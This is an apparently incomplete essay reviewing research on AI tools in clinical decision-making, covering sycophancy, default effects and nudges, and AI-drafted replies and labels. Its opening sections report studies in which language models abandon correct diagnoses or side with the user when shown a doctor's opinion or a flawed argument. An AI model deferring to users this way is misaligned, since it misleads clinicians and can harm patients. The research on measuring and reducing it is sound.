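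The reasons a person gives for an answer can influence a model more than the answer does. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, added a wrong answer to 20 counterintuitive probability problems. The answer alone reduced the models' accuracy by 11% relative to normal, and adding a flawed argument written by the researchers reduced it by 7%. When the flawed argument came from another model's failed attempt at the problem, accuracy fell by 34%. These figures are rough because there were so few problems, but they suggest a particular risk if a doctor works out her initial judgement with one AI tool and then asks another for a second opinion.

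### Hiding the doctor's answer from the model

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be independent, but this works poorly. Everett et al. and Lopez et al. both tried it, and the models' answers still moved towards the physicians' answers.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared telling a model to ignore information with withholding it. The researchers wrote 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates over cleaning, and gave both sides in full. Only the labels showed which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both favoured the user on average. Telling them to ignore who the user was reduced GPT-4.1's bias without removing it and had little effect on Qwen's. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 overcorrected and favoured the other party.

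The researchers then gave each model the verdict of a blinded copy of itself, which had read the same dispute with the parties labelled neutrally, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". This reduced bias much more than any instruction did, but some remained. GPT-4.1 accepted the blinded verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not. A designer should therefore show the user the blinded answer itself rather than rely on a model that knows the user's opinion to pass it on.

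In a hospital, the software could send the case to the model without the doctor's opinion and store the reply. The doctor would enter her estimate of 30% before the software showed her the model's 70%. This workflow is human-first for the doctor, but the model also answers without access to her opinion.

For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend training clinicians to get the AI's diagnoses before entering their own reasoning, a "model-first" workflow. But if the clinician reads those diagnoses before forming her own view, the workflow is AI-first, and it protects the model's judgement from her influence while exposing her judgement to the model's. Storing the model's reply until she has given her own answer protects both.

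Withholding the doctor's opinion from the model works only if the case description does not reveal it. The trial's cases were already written, but in practice a doctor often writes the summary herself. A phrase like "rule out pneumonia" reveals what she suspects, and her choice of which symptoms to mention may too. The model still needs her observations, such as crackling sounds in the lungs, so the software should remove only her conclusions, though these are not always easy to separate from her observations.

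There is good evidence that withholding the doctor's opinion from the model can improve the model's answer. The experiments by Lopez and colleagues show that a misleading opinion can make a model miss a diagnosis it would otherwise get right. It is less certain that doctors then make better final decisions, because neither Lopez and colleagues nor Everett and colleagues compared doctors' decisions when the model had seen their opinions with those when it had not. A trial could do so by having every doctor answer first and randomising whether the model receives her answer. The benefit would probably be largest when the doctor's answer is wrong and the model tends to conform to it.

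### After the answers meet

The model can also lose its independence later, when the doctor argues with it. Lopez and colleagues had models choose a diagnosis and then presented an argument for a different one. When GPT-4o had been right, a plausible argument for a wrong diagnosis changed its answer 97% of the time. GPT-5 with reasoning changed its answer only 6% to 7% of the time, but it also accepted a correct argument in only 26% to 28% of the cases where it had been wrong.

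Keeping a model's original answer in the conversation may help it to hold its position. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which the model Gemma 3 12B answered questions about the latitude of cities and then received advice. It changed its answer 13% of the time when it could see its first answer and 33% when it could not. Models, like people, evidently tend to stick with a first judgement. But the same study found that they gave opposing advice more weight than Bayes' rule would justify, so seeing the first answer only partly protects a model from giving way too easily. The doctor should be able to see the original answer too, since a model that now agrees with her may have been right before she objected.

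It is harder to say whether models defer more to the user's opinion when they hear it before answering or afterwards. SycEval, a widely used test of sycophancy, includes objections at both points. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that the early objections name a particular answer and the simplest late ones do not, so a difference in results could come from either the timing or the content.

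Some hospitals will have to use a chat tool that receives the case and the doctor's opinion together. For them, Lopez and colleagues tested the simple alternative of adding a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the doctor's input. With GPT-5, this recovered the 10.4 points lost to the misleading list and kept the benefit of the expert's list. It was less reliable against dangerous advice, as GPT-5 still repeated many of the next steps that reviewers had rated as potentially causing severe or fatal harm.

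## How pre-set options change decisions

The veterinary experiment used the same pre-set answers in both workflows, so it can't show how a different default would have affected decisions. Other researchers have studied defaults for decades, at first mostly in savings plans, organ donation and shopping, and later in the software that doctors use to order tests and drugs.

Three common explanations for default effects are that changing a default takes effort, that people may read it as a recommendation, and that they may feel they lose something by leaving it. A designer needs to know which one applies, because making a pre-filled diagnosis easier to delete will help only if the effort of deleting it was what stopped people.

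### The effort of changing

Effort can mean the work of switching or the work of deciding what to switch to. If people keep the default because switching takes work, making it easy to switch should remove most of the default's effect. If they keep it because deciding takes work, easier switching will make little difference, but help with the decision should weaken the effect.

Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, tested defaults with 949 employees of a mobile phone company in Afghanistan. An open lottery determined whether each employee started with 0% or 5% of their salary going into a new savings account. Employees could change the rate just by telling the human resources department, even by text message. Two months after the launch, those who had started at 5% were still 40 percentage points more likely to be saving. A promise to add 50% to whatever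 employees saved had about the same effect.

The researchers then tried to get employees to switch. Text messages about the account did not lead to significant switching, so most employees had probably not just forgotten about it. A financial consultation did work, especially the part that calculated how much they would save at different rates. Employees who generally favoured the present over the future were also more likely to keep the rate they started with. Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that people kept it mainly because choosing a rate took thought and they kept putting that off. A doctor can't put off a diagnosis for months, but she too may keep a pre-filled one because working out a better one is hard.

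Time pressure makes thinking harder, so on this account it should strengthen defaults. White and colleagues (2021) report in *The Limits of Defaults* that it does. Across their four experiments and a meta-analysis that added four pilot studies, the default had more influence when people decided quickly. When they took longer, its advantage was trivial or absent. The Afghan employees had months to decide and still kept the default, but they may not have spent much of that time thinking about the choice.

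### The default as a recommendation

People may also keep a default because they assume somebody chose it for a good reason. If so, the default should have more effect when they trust whoever set it, and no effect when they know it was set at random.

The Afghan lottery directly tested whether defaults work as implied recommendations. The employees could see that chance had determined their starting rate, and few seem to have thought 5% was a good one. Only 6 of 472 employees actively chose it, and most of those who opted in chose the maximum of 10%. The 40-point effect therefore can't have come from an implied recommendation, except perhaps among the minority who doubted that the lottery was random.

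This shows that a default can work without being a recommendation, but recommendations may still matter. Hospitals do not set their defaults at random, so a doctor can reasonably assume that someone thought about them. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2017 study in which defaults were less effective when people distrusted whoever had designed the choice.

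### Losses measured from the default

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. A person who treats the default as already theirs will see its advantages as things to lose and the alternative's advantages as gains. Loss aversion therefore predicts a default effect even if switching takes no effort or money and nobody has recommended anything. It also predicts that people will think first, and most, about the default's advantages.

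Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, asked 190 adults to imagine that a contractor had fitted light bulbs in their renovated home and was offering to swap them at no extra cost. Participants chose between cheap, inefficient incandescent bulbs and efficient but more expensive fluorescent ones. When the incandescent bulbs were already installed, 44% chose them, compared with 20% when the fluorescent ones were.

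Before choosing, the participants listed their thoughts about the decision. They tended to list the installed bulb's advantages earlier and to list more of them, and the thoughts they listed strongly predicted their choice. Afterwards they rated how much they had chosen an option because it was easier or because the contractor seemed to want it, but neither rating predicted whether they kept the default. Dinner and colleagues suggest that people look for reasons for one option at a time, starting with the default, and that the first set of reasons makes the second harder to recall.

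The ratings are weak evidence against the other two explanations because people are often wrong about what influenced them, as the experiment with AI summaries of product reviews showed. The order of the thoughts may also not have caused the choices, since people who already preferred a bulb would naturally list its advantages first. A third experiment addressed this by controlling which reasons participants listed first, and changing the order could weaken the default effect. For a pre-filled diagnosis, the equivalent would be to ask the doctor for evidence against it before evidence for it.

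The three causes can also act together. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two coders rate how strongly each default in their meta-analysis seemed to involve each cause. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or like the status quo, but not when they were harder to change. The last result may only mean that few of the experiments made switching difficult. Real defaults sometimes make switching difficult. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

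### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets on default effects, covering 73,675 people. The average effect of defaults was *d* = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. In studies of yes-or-no choices, the default changed the share choosing an option by about 27 percentage points. All these studies compared opposite defaults, such as enrolling people unless they opt out versus enrolling them only if they opt in. Replacing a blank field with a pre-filled one is a smaller change, so it would probably have a smaller effect.

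The effects also varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant and two were significantly negative. The confidence interval implies that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.6. If they follow a bell curve, a new default could easily have an effect anywhere between about −0.5 and 1.8. Defaults had larger effects in consumer choices than in other areas, and there was some evidence that they had smaller effects in environmental choices. Effects did not differ significantly between field and laboratory experiments.

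Roth, Waldman and Erev (2024) describe the two defaults that backfired in *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults*. In one study, fewer patients turned up for a repeat colonoscopy when the appointment had been made for them. This was arguably not strictly a default, because a patient who did nothing would miss the appointment. In the other, which posed a hypothetical question, fewer parents consented to having their sons vaccinated against HPV at school when consent was the default. Some may have refused because they objected to schools organising vaccination.

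Publication bias could have inflated the average, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign of this bias. One of their tests suggested instead that some large effects were missing, though they warn that such tests are less reliable when results vary this much.

Later work on nudges in general is less encouraging. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves every option open and the financial incentives much the same. Defaults are one kind of nudge. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a large collection of nudge studies with an average effect of 0.43. Correcting for publication bias reduced it to 0.04. For nudges that alter the structure of the choice, the category that includes defaults, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12 (95% credible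 interval 0 to 0.43), and the evidence for and against an average effect was about equal. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. The category also includes other changes, such as regrouping the options, so none of these figures is an estimate for defaults alone.

The correction is also disputed. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the statistical models assume the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If the average is near zero, such a curve implies that about half of all nudges backfire, yet 91% of the published estimates are positive. The models attribute this gap to many unpublished negative results. But the data would look much the same if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones.

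This is a good reason to doubt that the average effect is zero. Replication Index also calculates that nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. The positive half of a bell curve centred on zero has an average of about 0.8 standard deviations. The models put the standard deviation at 0.3 and 0.5, so this half would average about 0.24 or 0.40 even if the average across all nudges were zero. The averages of 0.26 and 0.44 therefore mostly reflect how much nudges vary, and a designer doesn't know beforehand whether a new nudge will work in the intended direction.

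The research blog Data Colada goes further and argues that averages over such different interventions are meaningless. For someone designing a form, the most useful evidence comes from studies of defaults like the one they are considering. The Afghan experiment shows that a default can have a large effect in the field. Hospital trials have had a wider range of results.

### Defaults in clinical ordering software

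*Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* (Raban, Gates and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 18 hospital studies. These studies included nine changes to defaults, and all nine moved care in the direction the hospital wanted. The table shows some of the results.

| Change to the default | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Platelet count pre-selected after a platelet transfusion | 7% | 59.4% |
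| Red-cell measurement pre-selected after a red-cell transfusion | 8.3% | 57.5% |
| Lung-function test pre-selected for asthma admissions | 18.8% | 55.9% |
| Antiseptic mouthwash ordered automatically on admission | 55.3% | 90.4% |
| Continuous heart monitoring no longer pre-selected | 79.1% | 21.3% |

The percentages are the shares of patients, transfusions or prescriptions that had the order. Most of the studies compared periods before and after the change, so other causes, such as a new guideline or a training course, could explain the results. Raban and colleagues rated none of the default studies as having a low risk of bias.

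The platelet study has better evidence than most because the hospital also reversed the change. Orders then fell from 59.4% to 7.5%, almost exactly where they had started. Another cause, such as a training course or a new guideline, would not have stopped having an effect on the day the setting changed back. The fall also suggests that the pre-selected box had not persuaded doctors that the count was worth ordering, or more of them would have kept ordering it. In Afghanistan, by contrast, employees who had started at 5% were still more likely to save after the trial ended, when everyone had to make an active choice.

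A default can work without anybody noticing it. *Surgeons' Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* (Chua, Thorne and colleagues, 2023) followed up a trial at a Michigan hospital that had cut the default opioid prescription after a tonsillectomy from 30 doses to 12 for patients aged 12 to 25. The hospital deliberately did not announce the change. Compared with a control group, the share of prescriptions for exactly 12 doses rose by 45 percentage points and the number of doses prescribed fell by 29%. Patients did not report worse pain control.

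Chua and colleagues interviewed 16 surgeons, and none said they had noticed the change in the default. Ten had written at least one prescription for 12 doses, and several of these believed the new default had not affected them. The interviews took place a year after the change, so some surgeons may have noticed it and forgotten. Most were trainees who spent only three months at a time in the department, so some may never have got used to the old number.

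Some prescribers described the default as a sign of the right amount to prescribe, and one said of the hospital's records software, "We're very hardwired to believe Epic." Others said they were in a hurry between operations and would not stop to override the default. The effort of changing it and the recommendation it implied may both have played a part, but interviews can't measure how much each contributed, especially when people did not know they had been influenced.

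Sant'Anna, Vilhelmsson and Wolf (2021) point out in *Nudging healthcare professionals in clinical settings* that unnoticed influence also raises an ethical problem, because the clinician has not really decided to do anything differently. But a default can work even when staff know about it. Ancker, Gossey and colleagues (2020) studied one such default in *Effect of an Electronic Health Record "Nudge" on Opioid Prescribing*. After announcing the change to staff by email, two organisations in New York set new prescriptions for short-acting opioids to open with the three-day supply recommended by national guidelines already filled in.

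| | Academic practice | Community health centre |
|---|---|---|
| Previous default | 7 days, 30 days or blank | Blank |
| Prescriptions for three days or less, just before the change | 12% | 44% |
| Estimated immediate effect of the change | +11 points | +7 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 8.5 to 14 points | −2 to 17 points |

At the academic practice, the share of prescriptions for three days or less rose from 12% to 31%. The estimated effect of the default is 11 points, less than the full 19-point rise, because the share was already rising before the change. At the health centre, the increase was not significant. Ancker and colleagues suggest that the default had less effect there because many prescribers already followed the guideline.

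Their explanation is plausible, but the data do not show that the effects differed. The health centre had far fewer patients, and its confidence interval includes the 11 points found at the academic practice. Also, some prescribers at the academic practice went from a pre-filled 30 days to a pre-filled three, while those at the health centre went from a blank field to a pre-filled number. We would expect the first change to have a larger effect even if both groups had started with the same habits.

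The health centre's results also suggest that saving keystrokes is not enough to change what prescribers choose. The new default cut the keystrokes for a three-day prescription from 24 to 9, but prescribers wrote 147 of these prescriptions in the six months after the change, compared with 148 in the six months before.

A default can also change the most common choice without changing the average. In one of the studies that Raban and colleagues reviewed, a new default for opioid prescriptions at discharge raised the share written for exactly 10 tablets from 21% to 43%, but the mean number of tablets did not change significantly. Increases for some patients must have roughly offset reductions for others. A hospital that counted only how many doctors accepted the new default would have considered it a success.

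All these defaults were the same for every patient, or at least for everyone having the same procedure. Raban and colleagues left out studies of predictive algorithms, so their results do not show how doctors respond to AI labels and drafts, which change from case to case.

### When advice makes disagreement costly

An AI recommendation can influence a doctor like a default even if the form starts blank. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this influence in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In the model, the recommendation gives the doctor information that changes how likely she thinks the disease is, and it also makes a mistake feel worse if she went against the advice than if she followed it.

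Suppose treating a healthy patient for pneumonia and leaving a sick one untreated are equally bad, with a loss of 1 each. If the doctor puts the chance of pneumonia at *p*, the expected loss is 1 − *p* if she treats and *p* if she doesn't, so she should treat when *p* is above 50%.

Suppose that a mistake costs her 1 more if it goes against the AI's advice. If the AI says "treat", not treating has an expected cost of 2*p* and treating has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so she treats when *p* is above 1/3. If the AI says "don't treat", treating has an expected cost of 2(1 − *p*) and not treating has an expected cost of *p*, so she treats only when *p* is above 2/3. McLaughlin and Spiess's general formula gives the same thresholds when every cost is 1. For an extra cost of Δ, the thresholds become 1/(2 + Δ) and (1 + Δ)/(2 + Δ).

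| Extra cost of a mistake against the advice | Doctor treats above, if the AI says "treat" | Doctor treats above, if the AI says "don't treat" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 20% | 80% |

Here *p* is the doctor's estimate after she has taken the recommendation into account, so the change in threshold adds to any change in her beliefs. With an extra cost of 1, she follows the AI's recommendation whenever her estimate is between 33% and 67%. For example, if her estimate is 40% after the AI recommends treatment, she treats, and the patient's expected cost is 0.6 instead of the 0.4 it would have been without treatment.

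McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this extra penalty can make a recommendation worse than none. In an invented example, half of a group of patients have pneumonia. The doctor alone diagnoses 70% of them correctly and the tool 60%, and their errors are independent. When she suspects pneumonia and the tool disagrees, the chance of pneumonia is still 61%, so she ought to treat. But she follows the tool, because 61% is below her 67% threshold for treating against its advice. When the tool suggests pneumonia and she disagrees, the chance is 39%, so she ought not to treat. But she does, because 39% is above her 33% threshold for treating when the tool advises it. She therefore follows the tool in every disagreement, and her accuracy falls from 70% to 60%.

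In the model, the extra penalty for wrongly overriding the AI could come from loss aversion or from the institution. If the doctor compares every result with what would have happened had she followed the AI, and counts losses double, her thresholds are exactly 33% and 67%. On the institutional side, overriding the AI and being wrong may lead to an audit, criticism or a lawsuit. A hospital is likely to be harder on a doctor who failed to treat a sick patient against advice than on one who ordered an unnecessary test. If only the first mistake carries the extra penalty, the thresholds are 33% and 50%, which leads to too much treatment.

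The effort of overriding works differently, because the doctor has to make it even when she turns out to be right. If she minds that effort a tenth as much as a mistake, the thresholds are 45% and 55%. This difference suggests a way to tell the causes apart. A doctor who is certain that the advice is wrong has no reason to fear a mistake, so only the effort could make her follow it.

The model does not by itself explain why order matters. In both human-first and AI-first workflows, the doctor has seen the recommendation by the time she makes her final decision, so the extra loss should be the same. The model would explain an order effect if a doctor who had recorded an initial judgement measured her losses from that judgement instead of from the AI's advice.

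### The remedies McLaughlin and Spiess propose

The best recommendation for a tool to give can differ from the decision it would make alone. If doctors are too reluctant to override one kind of recommendation, the tool should give it less often. For example, if they are too reluctant to override "treat", the tool could reserve it for patients at higher risk, even if it would treat more patients when deciding alone.

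McLaughlin and Spiess also suggest letting the tool output "don't know". This removes the penalty for disagreement when the tool's prediction is least certain, and it indicates to the doctor that the risk is intermediate. In the invented example, a tool that always output "don't know" would leave her accuracy at 70%. They prove that a well-designed tool with this option can do at least as well as the better of the doctor alone and the tool alone, provided that "don't know" carries no penalty of its own.

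Many tools show a probability instead of a recommendation, but a doctor may still read 70% as "treat". The proposal for these tools is to withhold scores near the treatment threshold. This gives doctors less information, so it would make decisions worse if they had no trouble disagreeing with the tool. If doctors do see the score, the model implies that the tool should not add an explicit recommendation, because it would give them no new information and could only distort the decision.

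McLaughlin and Spiess derived these results mathematically and did not test them on doctors. They assume that doctors interpret the advice correctly and that the hospital and the doctor agree on how bad each mistake is. If the hospital and the doctor disagree, it may help if the doctor follows the advice more often. For example, a surgeon who habitually prescribes too many opioids may treat patients better if departing from the advice makes her uncomfortable. A hospital would need to know how reluctant doctors are to depart from the advice before it could decide how often the tool should give no recommendation.

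### When following a default is reasonable

Keeping a default is sensible when whoever set it knew a lot about similar cases and wanted the right result, and when the doctor knows nothing that sets the patient apart. The 12-dose opioid default largely met the first two conditions, because the hospital had based it on how many doses earlier patients had actually taken. Many surgeons supported it more strongly once they learned this. But they had followed it without knowing where it came from, and one pointed out that other defaults in the same software were clearly wrong, such as a prescription for a single dose.

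People with no other information also have good reason to accept a default. In experiments by Roth and colleagues, participants chose repeatedly between two options, one labeled "recommended default for most users". At the start, 73% accepted it when they had to click on it and 90% when it was already selected. The label was their only clue, and the default did pay slightly more on average. With experience, though, many people turned against the default when it usually paid less than the alternative.

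Saving effort can also be a good reason to accept a default. Suppose a pre-filled diagnosis is right 95% of the time and a careful check would raise this to 97%. The check prevents one mistake in every 50 cases, so it is worth doing if one mistake does enough harm to justify the effort of 50 checks. That is almost certainly true for a dangerous disease, but it may not be for the wording of a routine note. A doctor who never checks can't make this comparison, because she doesn't find out how often the default is wrong.

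The third condition is the hardest to meet with AI. When everyone gets the same default, a doctor can ask whether her patient is unusual, for example whether he is in more pain than most people after the same operation. An AI tool has already adjusted its answer to the patient, so she also needs to know what information it used and how often it is right about patients like him.

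## AI output as a pre-filled answer, draft or ranking

An AI tool's starting answer can be a single diagnosis, a whole letter or a list. How hard it is to disagree with the answer depends on its form, as the pneumonia case shows.

| How the tool's output appears | If the doctor does nothing | What she must do to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia" beside a blank field | The field stays blank | Type another diagnosis, which is about as much work as typing "pneumonia" |
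| "Pneumonia" already in the field | The record keeps "pneumonia" | Delete it and type another diagnosis |
| A drafted letter to the patient | No letter goes out, but one click sends the whole draft | Find the wrong sentence, rewrite it and make the rest fit |
| A list of diagnoses with pneumonia at the top | The field usually stays blank | Read further down the list and compare |
| An order for antibiotics that goes through in ten minutes | The patient gets the antibiotics | Notice the order in time and cancel it |

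Only the filled field and the timed order are defaults in the strict sense. A draft is close to a default, because its wording stays unless the doctor changes it. A ranked list has no default unless the software also selects the top entry, but it makes one answer the easiest to find.

Most experiments on these displays compare AI output with no output. This changes the information people have as well as the default, so the experiments do not isolate the default's effect. Some also change the effort the task takes.

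### Highlighted labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, compared three ways of showing people the same suggestions from GPT-4. Crowdworkers read 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and chose which of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, applied to each. Five people labelled each quote. One group had no help. The other three groups saw the themes GPT-4 had picked, either as a line of text under the quote, as the same line with a note that they came from AI, or as highlighted options on the answer form.

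The researchers measured the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the annotators also gave.

| | At least three of five annotators | At least four | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| Suggestions, range across the three displays | 81–87% | 56–65% | 28–38% |

The 38% comes from the highlighted labels. Highlighting therefore added at most ten percentage points over the plainer displays, while showing the suggestions in any form added at least 20. Most of the effect came from seeing the suggestions, which changed the information people had. The significance test for the 38% compares highlighting with no suggestions, so it does not show that highlighting beat plain text.

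Schroeder and colleagues call the highlighted labels both "pre-highlighted" and "pre-filled", so it is also unclear whether they were a default. If annotators still had to click a highlighted label to choose it, the colour only made the suggestion more noticeable.

The nearly fivefold rise in unanimous agreement, from 8% to 38%, exaggerates how much individual annotators changed, because a single dissenter prevents unanimity. The figures for the three thresholds imply that an individual annotator gave a suggested label between 30% and 54% of the time without help, and between 65% and 78% of the time with it, which is still a large change.

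The suggestions did not save time. Annotators took 54 seconds per quote on average without help, 78 with plain text and 66 with highlighting. Those who saw suggestions also had to rate them, which may explain the extra time. They felt more confident in their answers than the unaided group but did no better on questions about their understanding of the task.

In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students accepted between 68% and 73% of suggested labels and rejected the rest, and the rate stayed about the same over two rounds. The paper treats this as a sign that the students remained critical. But they might have chosen many of the accepted labels unaided, so the rate doesn't show how strongly the suggestions influenced them.

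### Scoring a model on labels it suggested

Researchers often use human labels as the correct answers when they test a model. This is unfair if the people saw the model's answers first. Suppose a tool agrees with independent doctors on 70 of 100 X-rays. If doctors who see its answers adopt them in half of the other 30 cases, the tool will appear to be right on 85, although none of its answers has changed. In general, if the tool agrees with independent judgements at a rate *a*, and people switch to its answer in a share *s* of disagreements, its apparent accuracy is

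*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s*.

Schroeder and colleagues found such an increase in the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority labels of unaided annotators and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions as plain text. Llama 3.1, an open model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the annotators had seen Llama's suggestions instead.

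Some of the increase could be real improvement, if unaided annotators overlooked themes that the models found. The two models agreed with each other more (0.62) than either did with unaided people. People may have missed themes, but both models may also apply the themes differently than people do. The assisted labels can't settle the question because the models influenced them, so a fair test needs labels from people who have not seen the suggestions. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, cite this influence as a reason for having annotators judge before they consider any model output.

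AI suggestions can change a study's conclusions as well as a model's score. Unaided annotators found only four quotes in which the speaker had based a health decision on data. Annotators who saw plain-text suggestions found 19, which turned a rare motive into one of the more common ones.

### The work of saying no

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested more directly how the effort of disagreeing affects people's answers. They showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted but the researchers had in fact chosen. Participants had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect, and half of them also had to enter the right figure whenever they answered "incorrect".

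Requiring people to replace any figure they rejected made them reject fewer figures, so they accepted more wrong ones but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people without that requirement, and the difference disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for participants' characteristics.

Accuracy did not fall, even though four of the seven AI figures that counted towards the score were wrong, and discouraging corrections should do harm when most suggestions need correcting. Perhaps people who had to look for the right figure sometimes found that the AI had already given it, which would have prevented some unnecessary corrections. Participants made many of these. On one table, only 21% accepted the AI's figure, although it was right.

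The experiment keeps the suggestion the same and varies the work needed to reject it, but this may also change how carefully people check the suggestion. It doesn't test a default, because everyone had to choose an answer. The results suggest that if the pneumonia form required a replacement diagnosis, doctors would reject the tool's answer less often but wouldn't necessarily be less accurate.

### Errors in drafted replies

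A doctor who approves an AI-drafted reply to a patient approves many claims at once. If each reply makes ten claims that are each right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 18% of replies will contain at least one mistake.

Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies and had physicians review them. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. The rates were similar for false statements and missing information.

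These figures are for missed errors, not drafts sent unchanged. A physician can rewrite the greeting and shorten the advice but still leave the wrong dose in place. The figures also don't measure how much harm the draft did, because a physician who writes from scratch can forget things too. To measure the draft's effect, a study would need to compare errors in reviewed drafts with errors in replies that physicians wrote themselves.

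Human checking can remove many of the errors in a draft. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, reports that it reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The review also says that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians found only about half of the omissions, even with the source document beside them.

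Clinicians also filter drafts by choosing which to use. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an AI system to count errors in drafts of real replies. The drafts that clinicians used had 60% fewer errors, 0.27 per draft instead of 0.69. But a larger share of the remaining errors were subtle failures of clinical reasoning, such as not telling the patient which symptoms need urgent attention. Clinicians evidently discard drafts with obvious flaws more readily than drafts that read well but leave something out.

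### Draft or time saved?

A draft might change a reply because it saves time or because its words are already on the page. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) collected evidence on both. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Each question was answered once by a surgeon writing without AI, once by a surgeon editing a draft by GPT-4o, and once by a surgeon typing instructions for GPT-4o to revise its draft.

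| | Written from scratch | Draft edited directly | Draft revised by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of the answer | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Drafts that the surgeon changed | – | 24% | 35% |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time if the surgeon changed the draft | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |

Editing a draft took about as long as writing an answer. Surgeons saved time only on the three quarters of drafts they left unchanged, which brought the average down to 28 seconds. The figures imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each of these. The comparison is rough, because the drafts they changed may have been answers to harder questions.

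Some surgeons accepted advice they would not have written themselves. One draft told patients they could wash their hair after a week. A surgeon who would have said two weeks left it in because it was "not completely wrong". Surgeons edited the drafts when they disagreed strongly, but often didn't when they disagreed less. So a draft can influence a doctor even if she notices that it differs from what she would have said and could fix it in seconds.

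Other surgeons who didn't know how each answer had been produced still rated the assisted answers as more accurate and complete than the unassisted ones. They also rated 14 of the 144 unassisted answers as harmful, compared with seven drafts that surgeons had edited themselves and five that they had revised by instructing the AI. The assisted answers' greater length probably raised their completeness ratings, though several surgeons thought patients would prefer shorter answers.

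The effort of editing depends on more than time. When surgeons made changes, revising a draft by instruction was the slowest method, but they rated it the least demanding and changed more drafts that way (35% against 24%). The software handled the grammar and fitted new sentences into the text. Three surgeons did some of the work on their phones, where deleting a paragraph was tedious, and all three preferred giving instructions. With only nine surgeons, the difference in how many drafts they changed is suggestive at best, but it is what we would expect if easier corrections led to more of them.

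AI drafts can change physicians' replies to patients without saving time. Tai-Seale and colleagues examined 10,679 replies to real patient messages, comparing physicians who had GPT-4 drafts with others who did not. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that access to drafts was associated with more time spent reading, no change in the time spent replying, and significantly longer replies. The original study, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, illustrates how this can happen with a reply in which the physician kept the draft's first paragraph unchanged and added details about the patient to the second.

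Measured time savings can also differ from how much effort people feel they save. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and describes the time savings as inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their burden.

Some researchers estimate how much editing an AI reply needs by comparing it with what a clinician wrote. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations which concluded that editing drafts could take physicians longer than writing their own replies. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) similarly estimates the additions and deletions a draft would need. These methods measure how much a draft differs from an independent reply, so they overstate actual editing if doctors let small differences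 stand, as the surgeon did with the advice about washing hair. For the same reason, a low rate of editing does not prove that a draft is good.

How much of a draft clinicians use depends on whether it is already in the reply box. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a 16-week trial in the Netherlands, clinicians chose whether to start from the draft or from a blank reply. They chose the draft for 58% of 919 messages and kept more than a tenth of its text in 43% of those, or about a quarter of all replies. The Indian surgeons, whose drafts were already in the box, left 76% of them unchanged.

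The default could explain part of that gap, but so could the quality of the drafts, the language, and the fact that the Dutch clinicians were writing to real patients. A hospital could test the default's effect by generating a draft for every message and randomising whether it appears in the reply box or beside an empty one. Clinicians would have the same information in both versions, but copying the draft into the empty box would take a click, so the test would measure the combined effect of the default and that small effort.

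### Looking further down a ranked list

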